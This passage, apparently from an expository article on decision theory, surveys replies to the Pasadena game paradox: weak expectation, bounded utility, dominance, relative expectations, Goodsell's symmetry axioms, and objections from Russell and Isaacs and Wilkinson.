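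### Ignoring improbable outcomes

Sprenger and Heesen question the step from "very probably behind" to "overpriced". The weak expectation describes the average except in a set of outcomes with small probability, so it can guide a choice only if the player may neglect those outcomes. People neglect small risks when they cross the street, but Sprenger and Heesen argue that if neglecting improbable outcomes is acceptable, a player can reach any valuation by choosing which ones to neglect.

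They make the argument about the average of many plays, but it also applies to a single play. The Pasadena penalties from toss 12 onwards have a total probability of 1 in 3,072. If the player treats them as zero, the expected loss from the remaining penalties is finite while the expected gain from the prizes is still infinite, so the game is worth more than any finite amount. If the player instead treats the prizes from toss 11 onwards as zero, which have a total probability of 1 in 1,536, the game becomes infinitely bad.

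Sprenger and Heesen consider the reply that weak convergence covers every sufficiently large number of plays, not just one. They answer that the same manipulation is possible for each of those numbers. They also reject the reply that a player should neglect large prizes and large penalties evenly, because it assumes the privileged treatment that the rule was meant to justify.

The second reply deserves a little more credit than they give it. As Vallentyne and Lauwers note, the theorem about repeated plays adds the payoffs in order of size, so it truncates evenly without anyone having to choose to do so. This is a reason to favour ln 2 over the sums that other orders produce, but Sprenger and Heesen are right that it does not justify neglecting the remaining outcomes. A bet with a 99.9 per cent chance of winning $1 and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing $10,000 is terrible, even though it very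 probably leaves the player ahead. In repeated plays of an ordinary gamble, the expected distance between the average and the expected value shrinks to zero, so the rare bad runs stop mattering. In the Pasadena game, the expected distance between the average and ln 2 is infinite after any number of plays.

Their own proposal is to assume that utility is bounded, so that no amount of money can take it beyond certain limits. Consider a finite group of agents, each with a continuous, bounded utility function vᵢ that always increases with money. Sprenger and Heesen prove that, for any game with a weak expectation μ,

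vᵢ⁻¹(E[vᵢ(Sₙ/n)]) → μ as n → ∞.

The left side is the sure sum of money that agent i finds as good as a single payment equal to the average of n plays. All the agents' prices for this averaged game therefore approach μ, which is ln 2 for Pasadena and 1 + ln 2 for Altadena. Neglecting improbable outcomes is now harmless because, if no utility exceeds C in absolute value, outcomes with a total probability of ε can change the expected utility by at most 2Cε, which becomes arbitrarily small as n grows.

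The theorem applies to the average of the plays, not to their total, and the agents may still disagree about the total. It also does not settle the price of a single play. For example, someone whose utility for x dollars is x/(1 + |x|) values one Pasadena game at about $0.29. Someone with the same utility for gains, but for whom losses count double, would refuse to play once even for free. Both would pay close to $0.69 for the average of enough plays. Sprenger and Heesen accept this and see no reason to call either person irrational.

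## Replies that add axioms or restrict the gambles

Easwaran left the axioms as they were, but Hájek and Nover called for new ones in *Complex Expectations*. In their view, Fine's proof refutes the standard theory rather than resolving the Pasadena paradox, because no correct theory would permit a person to value the Pasadena game above the Altadena game.

A defender of Fine can reply that the axioms only require preferences to be consistent. They do not determine whether someone should prefer a week by the sea to a new coat, and nobody considers that a flaw. On this view, a person may coherently price the Pasadena game at $10 or at $3, and the choice is a matter of taste.

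That is a fair answer to the complaint that the theory gives the game no price, but it works less well for the Altadena game. The person's tastes are settled, since each extra dollar is worth one unit of utility. Given those tastes, the axioms imply dominance for gambles with finitely many payoffs. If a dollar is added to each of a million possible payoffs, for example, the person must prefer the improved game. The defender needs to explain why this requirement should not also hold when there are infinitely many payoffs.

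Colyvan had already proposed in 2006 to keep expected value and use dominance alongside it. In *Perplexing expectations*, Hájek and Nover welcomed having more decision rules but hoped that future research would unify them. The rules can't simply be used together, because dominance conflicts with one of the axioms.

### What dominance costs and what it leaves open

Dominance makes the St. Petersburg game better than any finite sum of money, so anyone who adds dominance as an axiom has to give up the Archimedean axiom, and therefore the idea that a real number can measure the worth of every gamble.

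Giving the St. Petersburg game an infinite price does not help either. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) imagine that Lin owns something worth more than any amount of money, such as a priceless artwork. The game always pays a finite amount, so by dominance Lin should keep the artwork rather than trade it for the game. The game is better than every finite sum but worse than anything that beats every finite sum, so no sure thing is exactly as good as the game.

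Dominance also leaves the price of the Pasadena game completely open. A gamble that dominates the Pasadena game must offer at least as good a chance of every large prize, so its weighted winnings have an infinite sum. A gamble that the Pasadena game dominates must carry at least as great a chance of every large loss, so its weighted losses have an infinite sum. No sure amount or gamble with a finite expected value can therefore dominate the Pasadena game or be dominated by it. A person who respects dominance can still value the Pasadena game at 10, but must then value the Altadena game at 11 or more. This is because the Altadena game dominates every version of the Pasadena game that adds a dollar only if the game ends within N tosses, and those versions are worth 11 − 1/2ᴺ.

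### Comparing gambles by their differences

Colyvan's relative expectation theory of 2008 compares two gambles without valuing either. You subtract the second gamble's payoff from the first's in each case, weight the differences by their probabilities and add them up. If the total is positive and doesn't depend on the order of adding, the first gamble is better. Altadena pays a dollar more than Pasadena in every case, so the total is 1 and Altadena is better. The theory also ranks what Colyvan calls the Petrograd game above the St. Petersburg game, because it pays a dollar more whichever toss ends the game, although both have infinite expected values.

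Meacham extends the theory to infinite totals, which lets it rank the St. Petersburg and Altadena games. Dominance can't rank them because the Altadena game pays more if the first toss is heads. The probability-weighted payoff differences, St. Petersburg minus Altadena, are −0.5 for heads on the first toss, then 1.25, then about 0.54, and the later ones approach 1. Their total is therefore infinite, and the extended theory ranks the St. Petersburg game higher.

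But we can't use relative expectations to decide whether to play the Pasadena game at all. The difference between playing and doing nothing is just the Pasadena payoff, so its expectation is the same conditionally convergent series. We also can't use them to compare Altadena with Pasadena if each game is decided by a separate coin. Any Pasadena payoff can then occur with any Altadena payoff, and the probability-weighted gains and losses both have infinite sums. Meacham finds this implausible, since using a second coin doesn't change the probabilities of the payoffs in either game. He proposes ranking each game's payoffs from worst to best and comparing them at the same percentile. Altadena is then a dollar ahead at every percentile, whether or not the games share a coin.

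Vallentyne and Lauwers combine Colyvan's rule with Easwaran's by taking the weak expectation of the difference between two gambles. On the combined rule, Altadena beats Pasadena by 1 and Pasadena beats doing nothing by ln 2. They also allow a value to be an interval. Meacham adapts one of their cases, a game whose payoffs have the same sizes as the Pasadena game's but different signs (2, 2, 8/3, −4, −32/5 and so on). With these signs, the running total of each payoff times its probability moves between 1 and 2 for ever. Valuing the game at the interval from 1 to 2 makes it better than doing nothing but doesn't rank it against a sure $1.50. Vallentyne and Lauwers accept that some gambles remain incomparable.

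### Goodsell's symmetry principles

Goodsell objects that rules of this kind may well be true but are too specialised to serve as basic assumptions. He looks for simpler axioms that would imply them.

His background theory keeps completeness, transitivity and independence. It assumes that expected value ranks all gambles with finitely many payoffs, and that there is an outcome at every level of utility. It replaces the Archimedean axiom with a dominance axiom that compares gambles by their chances of reaching each amount.

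To this Goodsell adds two symmetry principles:

- Multiplying every payoff of two gambles by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every payoff, does not change which gamble is better.
- Reversing the sign of every payoff in both gambles reverses which is better.

The reason for accepting the symmetry principles is that a choice between gambles should depend only on their probabilities and on how far apart the outcomes are in value. The principles concern new outcomes, since a player who gets twice as much at every toss is playing a different game. They therefore do more than allow a change of unit, which only gives new numbers to the same outcomes, as when a thermometer switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

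The last addition is a continuity axiom. Suppose the expected size of the difference between each gamble in a sequence and a limit gamble shrinks to zero. If every gamble in the sequence is at least as good as some gamble Y, then so is the limit. For example, take a Pasadena game that pays an extra dollar if it ends within N tosses. The expected difference between this game and the Altadena game is 1/2ᴺ, which shrinks to zero as N grows. A person who values the Pasadena game at 10 must then value the Altadena game at exactly 11.

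### Why the alternating St. Petersburg game is worth −1/2

In Goodsell's alternating game, the player loses $2 if the first heads comes on toss 1, wins $4 if it comes on toss 2, loses $8 if it comes on toss 3, and so on. The running total of the payoffs, each weighted by its probability, alternates between −1 and 0, and the game has neither a weak expectation nor a principal value. The symmetry principles still determine its value, by a proof of a few lines.

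Call the game P. On heads the player loses $2. On tails the player faces payoffs of 4, −8, 16 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. Those are the payoffs of P multiplied by −2, so

P = ½ × (−2) + ½ × (P with payoffs multiplied by −2).

Suppose P is better than a sure −1/2. Multiplying by −2 reverses the ranking, so the multiplied game is worse than a sure 1. By independence, P is then worse than an even mixture of −2 and 1. But that mixture is worth −1/2, which contradicts the supposition. Supposing P is worse than a sure −1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. By completeness, P is as good as a sure −1/2.

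The same technique shows that the Altadena game is worth $1 more than the Pasadena game, even without assuming continuity. Take an even mixture of Altadena and the Pasadena game with its signs reversed. If you reverse every payoff in the mixture and then add $1, you get the same mixture back, so its value must be $0.50 by the argument just given. An even mixture of Pasadena and its own reverse is worth $0, because reversing its signs changes nothing. Replacing Pasadena with Altadena in this second mixture therefore adds $0.50. Since the replaced game is only half of the mixture, Altadena must be worth $1 more than Pasadena.

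For the ordinary St. Petersburg game, the multiplier is 2 rather than −2. The game is an even mixture of $2 and the doubled game. If it were worth a finite v, the doubled game would be worth 2v and the mixture 1 + v, so v would have to equal 1 + v, which is impossible. The symmetry principles therefore exclude every finite value, even without dominance.

### From Highland Park to ln 2

Goodsell approaches the Pasadena game through another game he calls Highland Park, which has the same prizes but harsher penalties.

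| First heads at toss | Probability | Pasadena | Highland Park | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 8/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −16/3 | 1/12 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 32/5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/64 | −32/3 | −64/5 | 1/30 |

The differences 1/2, 1/12, 1/30 and so on come from grouping the terms of the alternating harmonic series in pairs: 1 − 1/2, 1/3 − 1/4, 1/5 − 1/6. They add up to ln 2, and because none is negative, the order of adding doesn't matter. Goodsell proves that, given his background axioms and the symmetry principles, the continuity axiom is equivalent to Colyvan's relative expectation theory. So the Pasadena game is better than Highland Park by ln 2, and the remaining step is to show that Highland Park is worth 0.

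Let Q be the gamble that a Highland Park player faces after learning that the deciding toss was odd-numbered. It pays 2 with probability 3/4, 8/3 with probability 3/16, 32/5 with probability 3/64, and so on. Highland Park's penalties are its prizes multiplied by −2, and each penalty is half as likely as the corresponding prize. Highland Park is therefore a two-thirds chance of Q and a one-third chance of Q multiplied by −2.

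If doubling Q's payoffs and halving the chance of playing it left its value unchanged, its prizes and penalties would cancel. But that can't be assumed, because a 50% chance of playing the St. Petersburg game with doubled payoffs, and otherwise getting nothing, is worth a dollar less than the original game.

For Q, Goodsell first multiplies the payoffs by four and divides the chance by four. The weighted differences between Q and the new gamble are 3/2, −1, −1/5, −3/35 and so on, and they sum to zero in any order, so this change doesn't affect the value. If doubling the payoffs and halving the chance made Q worse, doing it again would make it worse still. But the two steps together multiply the payoffs by four and divide the chance by four, which leaves the value unchanged. The same argument applies if doubling made Q better. So doubling doesn't change the value either, Highland Park is worth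 0, and the Pasadena game is worth ln 2.

The person in the earlier example values the Pasadena game at 10, the St. Petersburg game at 3 and the Altadena game at −5. Dominance rules out the values for St. Petersburg and Altadena. Continuity alone would change the Altadena value to 11 but could leave St. Petersburg at 3. The symmetry principles also put Altadena at 11, and they rule out 3 for St. Petersburg. Only symmetry and continuity together rule out 10 for the Pasadena game.

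Goodsell mentions that in 2014 Hájek counted six proposals, including Easwaran's, that give the Pasadena game the value ln 2. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since philosophers designed several of them with this game in mind. The symmetry argument is more persuasive because neither the Pasadena game nor an order of summation appears in its principles. Goodsell also proves that the whole set of axioms is consistent.

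### Complete orderings and bare distributions

Goodsell's consistency proof starts from an incomplete ordering, based on averages that leave out payoffs beyond a growing limit, and extends it step by step. Goodsell uses Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice, to guarantee that the extensions reach a complete ordering. Lauwers showed in 2016 that a mathematician who accepts only explicit constructions cannot accept completeness together with the other background axioms.

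Giving up completeness would matter most for the alternating St. Petersburg game. Without it, the proof shows only that the game is neither better nor worse than −1/2, so the two may be incomparable. They are incomparable in Goodsell's starting ordering, where the truncated averages alternate between −1 and 0. The Pasadena game is still worth ln 2 in that ordering. Fine is in no better position to resist Lauwers, because completeness is one of Fine's axioms too.

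Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009) attack a different assumption, that two gambles with the same probabilities of the same payoffs are equally good. In Meacham's simple version of the difficulty, a player holds a St. Petersburg ticket, and a friend offers to toss another coin to double the winnings or cancel them. The new gamble pays nothing with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on. It matches the St. Petersburg game except that it has a 1/2 probability of paying nothing instead of a 1/2 probability of paying $2. Dominance therefore requires the player to refuse a fair double-or-nothing bet.

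Suppose one ticket doubles on heads and another doubles on tails. The average of their two payoffs always equals the St. Petersburg payoff, yet each ticket is worse than the St. Petersburg game. Seidenfeld and his colleagues conclude that gambles with the same distribution can differ in value. If so, Goodsell's proofs fail at the start, because they repeatedly treat gambles with the same distribution as identical.

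Meacham prefers to accept the odd result about double or nothing. He argues that someone who cares only about money need consider only how likely each amount is, and that some principles about averages hold for finite gambles but fail for infinite ones. This seems the better choice, because otherwise two tickets with the same chances of the same sums could be worth different amounts, and the player would need some further feature of the tickets to justify the difference.

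### Excluding the gambles

All these difficulties disappear if nobody can face such gambles, and Goodsell distinguishes two ways to exclude them. In 1954, Leonard Savage put a finite limit on how good any outcome can be, while von Neumann and Morgenstern limited only the payoffs within each gamble.

Russell and Isaacs support the exclusion with a story about Lin, who values each dollar equally and respects dominance. She owns a St. Petersburg ticket, and a stranger across town offers her $100 plus another St. Petersburg ticket, settled by a different coin, in exchange for it. She pays $50 for the ride there. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own is still worth more than any finite sum, so she refuses the exchange and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so the trip was certain to leave her $50 worse off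 than staying at home.

Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, one gamble is better than another overall if the possibilities can be divided into a finite or countably infinite list of cases such that the first gamble is at least as good given each case and better given some. Savage's principle covers only finite lists. Russell and Isaacs argue that the standard defence of it, that nobody should choose a dominated plan merely because of new information, applies equally to infinite lists.

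Pricing the Pasadena game at ln 2 also violates the principle. In the version where the organisers first announce the group that contains the deciding toss, a ticket that pays one cent more than that group's expected value is better than the game whichever group they announce. But the ticket is worth only about $0.36, against $0.69 for the game.

If utility is bounded above and below, every gamble has an expected value and Fine's freedom to choose a value disappears, but the expected value can depend on the bounds. Suppose utility equals dollars up to a cap. With gains and losses both capped at a million, the Pasadena game is worth about 0.69. Capping gains at a million and losses at a thousand raises this to about 0.96, and reversing the two caps lowers it to about 0.42. Anyone who bounds utility therefore has to defend the particular bounds.

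The more serious objection is that value may have no limit. Goodsell notes that many plausible ethical theories imply this, although it has the uncomfortable consequence that for any probability, however tiny, some outcome is so good that a person should give up their life for that chance of it.

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues further that real choices may already resemble the Pasadena game. He assumes that lives count equally whenever they occur and that their value adds up. Even a small chance that someone will one day play a Pasadena game for such stakes would leave every present option without an expected value. Wilkinson admits that we might reasonably give this a probability of zero, and puts more weight on a model of the distant future. In it, civilisation spreads into isolated clusters that reproduce and die out independently, and life may turn out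 good or bad on average. A simplified version has a probability density of

p(v) = a / (b + |v|^1.5),

where v is the total value and a and b are positive constants. Large values are so probable that the positive and negative parts of the expected value are both infinite. The tails are also too heavy for a weak expectation. By expected value alone, an agent could not even say that two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future are equally good.

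Wilkinson calls the model very speculative, but his argument needs only some non-zero probability that the future behaves this way, because mixing such a gamble with an ordinary one doesn't remove the problem. This is a strong objection to simply banning the gambles, since people cannot choose which probabilities their evidence supports. It is a weaker objection to bounded utility, whose defenders can deny that value adds up without limit, though they must then accept that saving another billion lives adds almost nothing near the upper limit.
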